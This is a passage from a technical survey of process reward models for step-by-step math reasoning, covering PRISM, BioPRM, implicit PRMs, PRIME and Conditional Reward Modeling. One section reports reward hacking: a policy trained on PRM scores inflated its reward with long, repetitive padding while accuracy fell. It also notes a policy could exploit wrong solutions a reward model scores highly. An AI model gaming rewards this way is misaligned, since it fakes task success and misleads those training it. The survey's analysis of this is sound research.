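Search produces many alternative next steps after one prefix, but their grades have to come from noisy success rates. Human labels are more reliable, and PRM800K already has both a correct and an incorrect next step for some prefixes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, June 2026) presents PRISM, a training method meant to make PRMs accept fewer wrong steps. PRISM builds pairs from the human labels and adds a much larger number of artificial pairs.

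### How many wrong steps pass

On PRMBench, the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepts 69.3% of incorrect steps (its false-positive rate) and 95.4% of correct ones. ReasonEval-7B, another PRM, accepts 78.8% of incorrect steps, and GPT-4o accepts 41.8%. GenPRM-7B, which writes its verdicts as text, accepts only 26.1% of incorrect steps but also rejects nearly half of the correct ones.

Agrawal and colleagues blame the training labels and the loss. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a single wrong step makes a solution incorrect. They argue that training a PRM with cross-entropy on such data teaches it to accept whatever looks plausible.

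The figure is 14.2% mostly because Lightman and colleagues preferred to label convincing wrong solutions. In the first phase of labelling, which produced about 5% of the data, they had not yet begun selecting solutions this way, and 85.1% ended correctly. In the second phase, 13.2% did.

The step imbalance has a mild effect, shifting a classifier's logits by about one, which a stricter threshold can undo. It also can't directly explain the Qwen PRM's false positives, because that PRM was trained on filtered labels from sampled completions. Some of these false positives may instead arise because PRMBench defines error differently, counting redundant and circular steps as wrong even when their mathematics is valid. These are the Qwen PRM's two weakest categories.

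### The ceiling on best-of-N

The theoretical case for reducing false positives starts with a reward model that only accepts or rejects whole solutions. Best-of-N then amounts to picking at random among the accepted ones. Let *p* be the share of sampled solutions that are correct, α the false-positive rate, and β the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct solutions rejected. With enough samples the model almost certainly accepts at least one, and the chance that the chosen solution is correct approaches

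$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

The theorem in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* covers two special cases. If β = 0, the limit is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)α). With *p* = 0.3 and α = 0.5, this is 0.3/0.65, or 46%, and further sampling can't raise it. If α = 0 and the model accepts at least some correct solutions, the limit is 100%, so false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that PRM training should focus on reducing false positives.

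This asymmetry holds only when there are no false positives. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the ceiling with both the false positive rate α and the false negative rate β, which affect it only through the ratio α/(1 − β). When α is above zero, false negatives therefore lower the ceiling too. If α and β are both 0.5, the ceiling is 30%, no better than one random sample.

PRISM lowers the share of incorrect steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but also the share of correct steps accepted, from 95.4% to 87.3%. With *p* = 0.3, these changes raise the ceiling from 37% to 44%. If we ignored the correct steps that are rejected, we would calculate a rise from 38% to 48%.

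Those are error rates for steps, whereas the theorem concerns solutions. The ratio is the same for both if each wrong solution contains one wrong step, the model accepts a solution only if it accepts every step, and its decisions on different steps are independent. The factors for the other steps then appear in both acceptance rates and cancel in the ratio.

Real PRMs give graded scores, and best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score. The limit then depends on how often the very top-scoring solutions are correct, as Iyengar also shows. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) express this through the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct solutions accepted against the share of incorrect ones accepted as the threshold loosens. The limit depends only on the curve's slope at the strictest thresholds.

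Suppose a strict threshold accepts 20% of correct solutions and 1% of incorrect ones, and that this 20 to 1 ratio holds at stricter thresholds. With *p* = 0.3, best-of-N approaches 6/(6 + 0.7), or 90%. The same model might accept half the incorrect solutions at its usual threshold, where the binary formula gives 46%. Making the threshold stricter lowers the false-positive rate but doesn't change best-of-N, which doesn't use a threshold. A lower false-positive rate therefore helps best-of-N only if the model also ranks the top candidates better.

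### The step-contrastive loss

The argument for pairs comes from reinforcement learning. A common objective rewards a language model for high-scoring steps but penalizes it for moving far from a reference model. At a given prefix, the optimal policy multiplies each step's reference probability by *e*^(*r*/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one, where *r* is the step's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. For two possible next steps, the ratio of their probabilities is therefore the reference ratio times *e*^(*m*/λ), where *m* is the margin between their rewards. With λ = 0.1, a margin of 0.05 in favor of the correct step multiplies the ratio of correct to incorrect by 1.65. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the ratio unchanged.

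PRISM uses the Bradley-Terry loss to directly train the margin *m* = *r*₊ − *r*₋, where *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the scores of a correct and an incorrect step after the same prefix. The loss increases *m* with a gradient of size σ(−*m*).

Agrawal and colleagues call this the step-contrastive loss. Unlike a loss on inverted-label pairs, it compares steps with different content, so it doesn't reduce to cross-entropy. But it doesn't determine how scores at one prefix compare with scores at another. This matters when a policy generates whole solutions, because its earlier steps determine which prefixes it reaches.

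### Probabilities instead of logits

Bradley-Terry losses normally use unbounded scores, but PRISM's scores appear to be probabilities. Agrawal and colleagues state that *r* lies between 0 and 1, and they compare their loss with the cross-entropy −log *r*₊ − log(1 − *r*₋), which needs probabilities. The margin *r*₊ − *r*₋ therefore can't exceed 1, and the loss can't fall below −log σ(1) ≈ 0.31.

A floor on the loss does no harm in itself, but the gradients change too. Training acts on the logit behind each probability, and a probability near 0 or 1 barely responds to its logit. The gradient that pushes down the incorrect step's logit is σ(−*m*) × *r*₋(1 − *r*₋), and the last factor is tiny when *r*₋ is close to 1. The sizes of this gradient under three losses are:

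| Correct step's score | Incorrect step's score | Cross-entropy | Pairwise, on probabilities | Pairwise, on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.078 | 0.41 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.127 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

The bottom row shows the error that PRISM is meant to fix, a wrong step that the PRM scores as almost certainly right. When the pairwise loss is computed on probabilities, it pushes this step's score down less than that of the wrong step in the top row, which the PRM already scores at 0.05. If the loss were computed on logits, the push on the bottom row's wrong step would be about 100 times as strong. If the released models were trained as the paper describes, switching to logits looks like an easy improvement.

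The two middle rows use examples from the paper. Agrawal and colleagues regard scores of 0.85 for the correct step and 0.80 for the wrong one as mostly a success, because the order is right. They argue that cross-entropy pushes the 0.80 down so hard that it may suppress valid reasoning the two steps share. Their point about ranking is fair, but at a threshold of 0.5 the wrong step is still a false positive, the kind of error they set out to reduce.

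As in *rStar-Math*, bounded scores also lose some gradation. Suppose annotators prefer one type of step to another in a share *q* of otherwise similar pairs. The loss is lowest when the two steps' scores differ by log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which reaches 1 at *q* of about 0.73. For larger *q*, the loss is lowest at scores of exactly 1 and 0, so preferences of 75% and 99% have the same target scores.

### Future steps as hard negatives

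Existing PRM800K labels yield about 26,000 pairs, taken from prefixes where annotators labelled several candidates for the next step. For example, on a problem about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, one prefix has five candidates, two marked negative and three neutral. If neutral counts as correct, this prefix yields six pairs.

PRISM needs more pairs than that, including hard negatives, which are incorrect steps plausible enough to get high scores. Steps from other problems are too easy to reject, deliberately corrupted steps may contain telltale artifacts, and mistakes written by a language model need checking. Agrawal and colleagues instead take a later step from the same solution and treat it as a wrong continuation of the current prefix. This method, which they call temporal lookahead, brings the total to about 220,000 pairs, so nearly nine in ten are artificial.

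A correct solution to 3(x + 2) = 21 might go from "3x + 6 = 21" to "3x = 15" and then to "x = 5". Lookahead pairs "3x = 15" with "x = 5" as competing continuations of "3x + 6 = 21" and labels "x = 5" as wrong. Training then pushes the score of "x = 5" below that of "3x = 15", even though "x = 5" is true and easy to verify.

Such a pair changes the meaning of the score. A PRM trained on human labels estimates whether an annotator would accept a step, whereas lookahead trains it to recognize the step that comes next. The two often agree, because a later step may use a quantity that the solution hasn't defined yet or state a conclusion without support. Lightman and colleagues also told annotators to label a step negative if it is inappropriate in context or contains a calculation that isn't easy to verify. Many premature steps would be labeled negative under those instructions, but "x = 5" would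 not.

Chi and Wang check most of their planted errors with a prover, which would remove "x = 5" because it follows from the prefix. They exempt structural errors, such as steps in the wrong order, which can be wrong as reasoning even when the statements are true. A similar filter on lookahead pairs could keep the steps that truly depend on missing work and drop harmless shortcuts. Without one, a PRM may give a lower score to a model that condenses its working than to one that writes out every line, even when both are right.

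### A curriculum that drops the worst mistakes

PRISM trains on easy pairs first. It measures difficulty by the PRM's margin, so a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 is easy and one with 0.6 and 0.5 is hard. PRISM discards pairs with a negative margin as too difficult to learn from reliably and sorts the rest into four bins, with margins of 0.5–1, 0.3–0.5, 0.2–0.3 and 0.1–0.2.

This filtering leaves 12,000 of the 26,000 pairs from human labels and 132,000 of the full 220,000. Of those 132,000, 75,000 are in the easiest bin. The discarded pairs include every case where the PRM scores the incorrect step above the correct one, the clearest examples of the fault PRISM targets. Some of these are surely labelling errors, so dropping them also removes noise. But the remaining training mostly widens the margins on pairs the PRM already ranks correctly.

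### Separating the loss from the data

The PRMBench results for the Qwen PRM, before and after further training, are:

| Further training | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps accepted | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 95.4 | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 92.4 | 67.0 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs, curriculum | 60.6 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| Pointwise loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 94.0 | 65.6 |
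| PRISM (pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, curriculum) | 47.1 | 87.3 | 68.0 |

To isolate the effect of the loss, Agrawal and colleagues also trained the Qwen PRM with each loss on identical correct and incorrect steps. The false-positive rate was 67.26% with the pointwise loss and 61.75% with the pairwise loss. PRMBench has about 13,000 incorrect steps, so sampling error can't account for a difference of 5.5 points. The *rStar-Math* ablation lacked this kind of control. With it, the pairwise loss did better, at least on this measure.

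The future-step negatives reduced false positives much further, but only with the pairwise loss. With that loss and the curriculum, going from 12,000 to 132,000 pairs cut the false-positive rate by 13.5 points. With the pointwise loss, the rate on 132,000 pairs was still 67.0%. No run used the pairwise loss on 132,000 pairs without the curriculum, so the last two rows of the table differ in both loss and curriculum. The curriculum probably matters little, since it lowered the rate by only half a point on the 12,000 pairs.

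The pointwise run changed surprisingly little. Half the steps in its training pairs were labeled 0, and many were chosen to be hard, yet the classifier still accepted two-thirds of incorrect steps. The paper gives no learning rate for either loss, and a better-tuned pointwise run might have narrowed the gap.

PRISM also accepts fewer correct steps, as one would expect from a stricter threshold. Such a change could by itself produce most of the drop in accepted incorrect steps from 69.3% to 47.1%. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect steps follow two normal curves of equal width. If the original Qwen PRM used a threshold at which it accepted 87.3% of correct steps, it would accept about 49% of incorrect ones, close to PRISM's 47.1%. With logistic curves the figure is 43%, slightly better than PRISM's. There is probably still some real improvement, because Agrawal and colleagues plotted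 both error rates across many thresholds and report a better trade-off for PRISM.

The ProcessBench results look similar. On the MATH subset, the PRM found 72.6% of first errors after the third round of the curriculum, up from 67.0% before PRISM training. It recognized 82.0% of error-free solutions as correct, down from 91.1%. These changes nearly cancel out in the F1 score, which went from 77.2 to 77.0. The average F1 over all four subsets fell from about 73 to about 72.

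An appendix to the paper gives a proof that pairwise training lowers the false-positive rate at any fixed rate of accepting correct steps. The proof assumes that, compared with cross-entropy, pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of incorrect steps by the same amount, which is already close to the conclusion. The plot cited to support this assumption covers only incorrect steps, and PRISM accepts fewer correct steps than the pointwise model does, so the scores of correct steps don't seem to have risen.

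By category, the largest gain on PRMBench was for circular reasoning, from 55.0 to 66.0. Missing premises rose from 57.7 to 62.4, while the average for the group of categories that tests soundness stayed at 71.0. Most of the circular-reasoning gain came from the 12,000 pairs from human labels, which raised that score to 63.2 before the artificial pairs were added. The artificial pairs, whose future-step negatives train a PRM to notice steps that don't belong, mainly reduced acceptance of both correct and incorrect steps and added only 0.7 points to the overall score.

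### Search and policy training with PRISM

Agrawal and colleagues tested guided beam search and best-of-N on 100 problems from MATH500, on AIME 2024, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. PRISM did better than the original Qwen PRM in every setting, with reported improvements of up to 22% for guided search and up to 33% for best-of-N. The gains were especially large when a Llama model wrote the solutions, rather than one from the PRM's own Qwen family. With 100 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the smaller gains on MATH500 mean little individually, and the consistent improvement across settings is better evidence.

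PRISM's best-of-N adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and chooses the answer with the largest total, whereas the procedure in the theorem keeps the single highest-scoring solution. When totals decide the answer, stricter scores can help without any change in ranking. Suppose three solutions share a wrong answer and score 0.80 each, while two solutions with the right answer score 0.95 each. The wrong answer wins by 2.40 to 1.90. If a stricter PRM gives the wrong solutions 0.50 each and the right ones 0.85 each, the right answer wins by 1.70 to 1.50, even though every right solution outscores every wrong one in both cases. The improvements in search are useful to anyone who votes this way, but they aren't clean evidence that PRISM orders solutions better.

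For policy training, they used each PRM as the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Reward model | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | Minerva | Olympiad | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | 31.16 | 3.61 | 14.20 | 6.25 | 5.04 | 0.00 |
| PRISM | 42.53 | 9.64 | 15.80 | 5.88 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The gain of 11.4 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, is substantial. Results on the harder sets are mixed, and all the scores are very low. The comparison omits the model's scores before training, so it shows that PRISM was the better reward on GSM8K but not that either reward improved the model.

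### BioPRM: pairs that differ in one field

PRISM's two steps share a prefix but may differ in everything else, including length, wording and how much progress they make. A pair isolates an error better if the error is the only difference. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to laboratory protocols, where a verifier has to find faulty steps before anyone runs the experiment.

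Each step of a protocol has an action, a list of objects and a list of parameters. For instance, a step in one protocol for assembling a genome is to align "fastq reads" with "draft assembly" using a program called minimap2. The incorrect version of the protocol differs only in replacing "fastq reads" with "draft assembly", so the step aligns the draft assembly with itself.

A language model planted the errors and proposed the labels. People with biological expertise then reviewed the protocols that the team had collected itself, but not those from an existing dataset. The two protocols in a pair must answer the same request and have the same number of steps. One must be fully correct, and the other must have exactly one error, which changes only one field of the faulty step. These rules yield 10,586 pairs. The error is a wrong parameter in 4,811 of them, a wrong object in 3,477 and a wrong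 action in 2,100. The other 198 contain what Shao and colleagues call state errors, such as using a material that no earlier step has prepared.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to classify each step, the type of each error and the whole protocol. The second continues this classification and adds the pairwise loss. The model gives each step an error logit and a correct logit, and its score *d* is the first minus the second, which is the label gap with its sign reversed. For a faulty step and its correct twin, the second-stage loss is

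$$L = L_{\text{classification}} - 0.10\,\log\sigma\big(d_{\text{faulty}} - d_{\text{correct}}\big).$$

This combination avoids two of PRISM's problems. The scores are logits, so the margin has no upper limit and the gradient doesn't vanish for confident mistakes. The classification loss also ties the scores to the labels, so one threshold can apply to all protocols. The ranking term has a weight of 0.10, which keeps it a small correction to ordinary training.

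The ablations gave these results on a test set of 2,649 protocols. Average precision measures how well the scores rank faulty steps above correct ones, and F1 combines precision and recall in flagging faulty steps.

| Model | Average precision, steps | F1, steps | F1, whole protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one only | 83.95 | 76.39 | 83.93 |
| Stage one, steps scored without the full-protocol summary | 80.63 | 73.17 | 83.86 |
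| Stage one, no training on error types | 83.71 | 75.60 | 83.70 |
| Stage two, classification only | 82.34 | 73.99 | 82.44 |
| Stage two, with ranking (BioPRM) | 84.17 | 76.92 | 84.12 |

Ranking raised average precision by only 0.22 points and step F1 by 0.53 points over the model at the end of stage one. Gains this small could easily be chance, since BioPRM finds 70% of the 1,342 faulty steps in the test set, and that figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Shao and colleagues emphasize the larger gains over continued classification, 1.83 and 2.93 points, but continued classification made the model worse than it was at the end of stage one. The ranking term seems to have prevented a decline more than it improved the model. Giving the step classifier a summary of the whole protocol helped much more, raising average precision by 3.32 points.

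Even the comparison within stage two doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. With ranking, each training batch contains two extra protocols, so the model processes about three times as many per update. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control with matched computation, starting point and sampling, and they trained each version only once. A useful control would apply cross-entropy to the same extra protocols, which already have labels. If that prevented the decline just as well, the benefit would come from seeing the protocols again rather than from comparing them.

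BioPRM's step F1 is 76.9, compared with 57.7 for the best prompted language model, but BioPRM was trained on errors planted in the same way as those in the test. It does worst on state errors, finding only 49% of them. The rule for making pairs may contribute, because whether a prerequisite is missing often depends on what other steps leave out, and changing one field of one step rarely captures that.

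## Step scores from labels on whole solutions

Labeling individual steps takes a lot of computation even without human annotators. Sampling eight completions from each step of a ten-step solution requires 80 more generations, whereas checking its final answer requires none. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) train an outcome reward model on final-answer labels alone and then read step scores from it. They call the result an implicit PRM.

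### A reward made from two language models

An implicit PRM consists of a language model in training, π, and a frozen reference copy, π_ref. The reward for a whole solution *y* is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. This is the reward that DPO uses, here applied to whole solutions instead of verdict words.

A language model's probability for a solution is the product of its probabilities for the steps, each given its prefix. The log-ratio is therefore a sum over steps. If *a*ᵢ is step *i* and *a*₍<ᵢ₎ is its prefix, the running total after step *t* is

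$$q_t = \beta\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid a_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid a_{<i})}.$$

A step's score is the change in this total, *q*ₜ − *q*ₜ₋₁. With invented probabilities and β = 1, the three-step example gives:

| Step | Reference probability | Trained probability | Step score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3x + 6 = 21" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| "3x = 15" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
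| "x = 6" | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.61 | −1.02 |

The running total can also be read as a forecast. Suppose the reference model finishes the solution from step *t* in every possible way, and average *e*^(*r*/β) over the results. The steps already written contribute a fixed ratio, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid a_{\le t}\right] = \frac{\pi(a_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{\le t})}\sum_{\text{endings}}\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{ending})\,\frac{\pi(\text{ending})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{ending})} = e^{q_t/\beta}.$$

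The reference probabilities cancel in the sum, and the trained model's probabilities for all endings add up to 1. Taking logs gives *q*ₜ = β log E[*e*^(*r*/β)]. Yuan and colleagues call this the step's Q-value, since it is a kind of average of the final reward.

To check this on the example, suppose the only alternative to "x = 6" is "x = 5", which has probability 0.90 under the reference model and 0.98 under the trained model. The whole-solution ratio is then 1.96 for the correct ending, "x = 5", and 0.36 for the wrong ending, "x = 6". The average of these ratios under the reference model is 0.9 × 1.96 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 1.80, and log 1.80 = 0.59, which equals the running total after "3x = 15".

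### What the running total estimates

This exponential average lies between the ordinary average of the final rewards, which soft labels estimate, and their maximum, which hard labels approximate. Yuan and colleagues argue that it could therefore avoid the errors of both kinds of label. But when β is small, it is close to the maximum. Suppose right solutions score 1 and wrong ones score 0. At β = 0.05, *q*ₜ is 0.97 when the reference model succeeds half the time and 0.88 when it succeeds 10% of the time, while the ordinary averages are 0.5 and 0.1.

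The formula also holds for any two language models, trained or not. It averages the model's own reward, so *q*ₜ predicts success only if that reward separates right from wrong solutions, including ones absent from the training data. Training with DPO cut the model's own accuracy on MATH500 from 45.2% to 25.8%. The trained model's probability for a solution is the reference probability times *e*^(*r*/β), so accuracy would have risen if right solutions consistently got higher rewards than wrong ones. The drop suggests that some wrong solutions outside the training data get high rewards, which would distort the Q-values of the steps leading to them.

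### Training on pairs or on single solutions

A developer can train the same reward with either DPO or cross-entropy. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference in reward between a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Cross-entropy uses the reward of each individual solution as the logit.

To compare these, Yuan and colleagues trained PRMs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. They also trained a *Math-Shepherd*-style PRM on the same solutions, which, including the extra completions, took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. They tested best-of-N on solutions from three language models, and the average below covers all three at N = 4, 16 and 64.

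| Training | Average | Mistral-7B, N = 64 | Llama-8B, N = 64 | Llama-70B, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 50.4 | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Cross-entropy, balanced within each problem | 49.0 | 26.2 | 54.6 | 72.0 |
| *Math-Shepherd*-style step labels | 47.8 | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 |

DPO did best, but some of its advantage comes from how its data is selected. Pairing requires equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for each problem. Training with cross-entropy on data with the same balance almost eliminated its 5-point deficit on the Llama-70B solutions. Cross-entropy was also the best of the implicit PRMs when the scores were used to weight a majority vote instead of to choose a single solution.

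The starting model also accounts for some of the gain. One random sample is right 39.1% of the time on average, and choosing solutions by the untrained Llama model's own probabilities raises this to 45.8%.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. They trained DPO and cross-entropy versions on one right and one wrong solution per problem, using four base models. In best-of-N, DPO averaged 26.3, 46.7, 7.7 and 19.9, while cross-entropy averaged 25.1, 46.7, 8.4 and 20.3. With balanced data, neither loss was consistently better.

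Pairs of right and wrong solutions become scarce when there are few solutions per problem. If a language model solves a problem 90% of the time, two samples include such a pair only 18% of the time, compared with 57% for eight samples. DPO has to discard problems without a pair. Yuan and colleagues found that DPO was undertrained with two solutions per problem, while cross-entropy improved on random selection for all three language models even with one.

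They also tried further training on *Math-Shepherd*-style step labels, which left the DPO version's average practically unchanged (50.1, compared with 50.4 before). They caution that noisy labels or an unsuitable training method could explain this.

### PRIME: updating the reward model during reinforcement learning

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable during reinforcement learning, because the policy (the model being trained to solve problems) starts to write solutions unlike those the reward model learned from. Updating a conventional PRM would require new step labels. An implicit PRM needs only final-answer checks, which the policy's training already produces. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, build their method, PRIME, on this. The policy, the implicit PRM and the reference all start as copies of one model. Each round then works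 as follows:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, usually four, and a program checks the final answers.
2. A filter drops problems with unsuitable success rates.
3. The implicit PRM scores every token of the remaining solutions.
4. Cross-entropy on the final-answer labels updates the implicit PRM.
5. The policy trains on the sum of two signals, one from the answer checks and one from the token scores, each measured relative to the other solutions to the same problem.

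The implicit PRM starts identical to the reference model, so every token initially scores zero. It learns which solutions are correct only from the policy's own attempts.

PRIME improved on its starting model by an average of 15.1 percentage points, but answer checks alone provide much of that gain. After 240 steps of the same reinforcement learning algorithm, the average over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks was 41.0 with PRIME and 36.9 with answer checks alone. With three other algorithms, PRIME's advantage was between 1.7 and 3.6 points. PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, and each step took about 28% longer, so training was roughly twice as fast overall.

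Later comparisons found smaller effects. In tests by Gao and colleagues, PRIME scored 0.7 and 0.9 points higher than answer checks on two Qwen models and 0.3 and 0.6 points lower on two Llama models, though the answer-check runs used a different algorithm from PRIME's default. Scores on the six benchmarks in *Linking Process to Outcome* average 44.5 for PRIME and 43.7 for answer checks.

The evidence for updating the reward model is more convincing. Cui and colleagues trained another implicit PRM in advance on 500,000 extra samples and then froze it. Its accuracy on the policy's solutions started high but fell steadily during training, while the accuracy of the updated models rose. The loss used for the updates hardly mattered, since the average after 96 steps was 32.4 with DPO and 32.3 with cross-entropy. They chose cross-entropy because it needs less memory.

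Cross-entropy requires a yes-or-no result. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) instead uses a DPO loss on pairs of whole attempts at a task. This loss is a Bradley-Terry model in which each attempt's score is the sum of its step rewards. It requires only knowing which attempt went better, so it also suits tasks with graded results.

### Conditional Reward Modeling

*Linking Process to Outcome*, published at ICLR 2026, objects that an implicit PRM ties only the total reward to the outcome and leaves the share of each step unclear. It also criticizes ordinary PRMs for judging steps in isolation, and PQM for ranking steps within a solution without giving scores a common scale across solutions. Its alternative, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), predicts *h*ₜ, the probability that step *t* is the first to go wrong given that all earlier steps were right. The probability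 that the solution is still on track after step *t*, and the reward for that step, are

$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k), \qquad r_t = \log S_t - \log S_{t-1} = \log(1-h_t).$$

For the example, this might give:

| Step | Chance of staying right, 1 − *h*ₜ | Still on track, *S*ₜ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3x + 6 = 21" | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| "3x = 15" | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| "x = 6" | 0.30 | 0.28 | −1.20 |

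The rewards now add up to log 0.28, where 0.28 is the predicted chance that the whole solution is right.

Despite the emphasis on outcomes, CRM trains on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels. A right solution with *T* steps has the loss −log *S*_T. A wrong solution whose first error is at step *z* has the loss

$$-\log(1-S_T)\;-\;\log\Big[h_z\prod_{t<z}(1-h_t)\Big].$$

In the example, the two terms are 0.33 and 0.43. The second term and −log *S*_T are sums of per-step cross-entropies, as in the first-error distribution that Gadetsky and colleagues describe, so CRM adds only the first term to ordinary cross-entropy. CRM scores a whole solution by the product of its step probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues had already done.

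This weakens the criticism of ordinary PRMs, which also read the prefix before scoring a step. The measured differences in ranking are correspondingly small. When the researchers pooled solutions to different problems and ranked them by score, the area under the precision-recall curve on MATH500 was 0.801 for CRM, 0.781 for an ordinary PRM and 0.776 for PQM. On GSM-Plus, it was 0.850 for CRM and 0.845 for the ordinary PRM.

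### Reward hacking with and without CRM

The differences were much larger in reinforcement learning without answer checks. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each PRM's scores as the only reward. With the ordinary PRM and PQM, the rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the responses became long and repetitive. On one problem about an arithmetic sequence, the model began a normal solution and then wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over. With CRM, training remained stable. Averaged over six benchmarks, the accuracies were:

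| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 |
| PQM | 36.6 |
| CRM | 48.5 |
| Answer checks only | 43.7 |
| CRM and answer checks | 49.7 |

CRM's 4.8-point lead over answer checks depends heavily on AIME 2024, where it solved 13 of 30 problems, compared with 9 for answer checks. Without that benchmark, the lead is about 3 points. CRM's lead over the other two PRMs is too large and consistent to depend on one benchmark.

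The sign of the rewards may partly explain the difference. If rewards are probabilities and the training algorithm adds them up, each repeated line that scores 0.98 adds 0.98 to the total. Under CRM, the same line subtracts 0.02, so padding never raises the total. But the sign can't be the whole explanation, because training also failed when the researchers used the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores. In that case, the responses became very short.

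The paper justifies CRM's reward with a theorem on reward shaping, under which adding the change in a "potential" at each step leaves the best policy unchanged. Here the potential is log *S*ₜ. The added rewards sum to the final potential minus the initial one, and the final potential differs between solutions, so the theorem doesn't protect against errors in CRM's predictions. Without answer checks, a policy could gain by writing wrong solutions that CRM scores highly. This didn't happen in the paper's experiments, but they don't rule it out.

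### Progress toward the answer and the location of errors

CRM depends on its step labels. Without the term for the position of the first error, its best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. Using that term on 10% of the eligible data raised accuracy to 47.6%, and using it on half raised accuracy to 55.0%. A plain outcome reward model, which also has no step labels, reached 49.2%, so missing labels don't fully explain the drop. CRM's product of step probabilities seems to work badly as an outcome model when nothing indicates where the errors are.

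An implicit PRM's loss also depends only on a solution's total score, which was −1.02 for the wrong solution in the first table. A model that assigned all of this to "3x + 6 = 21" and zero to the other two steps would have the same loss on that solution. The loss gives every step score the same gradient, as when inverting all labels at once, so only other solutions can correct the mistake. If one of them starts with the same two steps but ends in "x = 5", training on its label of 1 raises the score of "3x + 6 = 21". With correct rewards for every possible ending, the formula for *q*ₜ would determine all step scores exactly, but real training sets contain only a few solutions per problem.

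Gao and colleagues therefore train the running total directly. After every token, their model, IPVRM, divides the total by the number of tokens so far and uses the result to predict the final outcome. Each prefix of a wrong solution gets a label of 0, even if its steps are correct. Such labels are reasonable for a forecast because they average out over all the solutions that share a prefix. The table compares IPVRM with the cross-entropy version of the implicit PRM.

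| Base model | Best-of-N, implicit PRM | Best-of-N, IPVRM | ProcessBench, implicit PRM | ProcessBench, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

For three of the four base models, choosing among finished solutions barely improved, while finding errors improved by 3 to 8 points. The implicit PRM had already learned most of what it needed for best-of-N from whole-solution labels, but much less about individual steps. Part of its weakness on ProcessBench may come from formatting, since the training solutions had tagged sections such as ASSESS and VERIFY that ProcessBench solutions lack. Search results also suggest that its step scores are weak. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, beam search on MATH500 with 100 samples reached 52.6% with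 a 7-billion-parameter implicit PRM, compared with 60.7% with an outcome reward model and 60.1% with an ordinary PRM.

Even a perfect estimate of the chance of success can miss errors. A valid step can lower that chance more than a harmless slip does, as with the squared and miscopied equations that PQM misranks. A threshold on the estimate, or on its change between steps, can then flag the valid step and miss the slip. Final-answer labels can't fix this, because they are the same whether the model avoids an error or makes one and recovers.

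Gao and colleagues also varied how much weight each part of a solution gets in training. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, emphasizing early tokens raised the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 from 45.2 to 43.1. Emphasizing late tokens lowered the ProcessBench score to 37.2 and raised best-of-N accuracy to 46.5.

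## What a Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, and the training data record only which item in a pair is better. This holds whether the pair is two next steps, two whole solutions, or one step under two labels. The loss and data therefore don't determine some things people want from a step score, such as a fixed zero or a measure of how bad an error is. Inverted-label pairs avoid only some of these problems.

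### Shift

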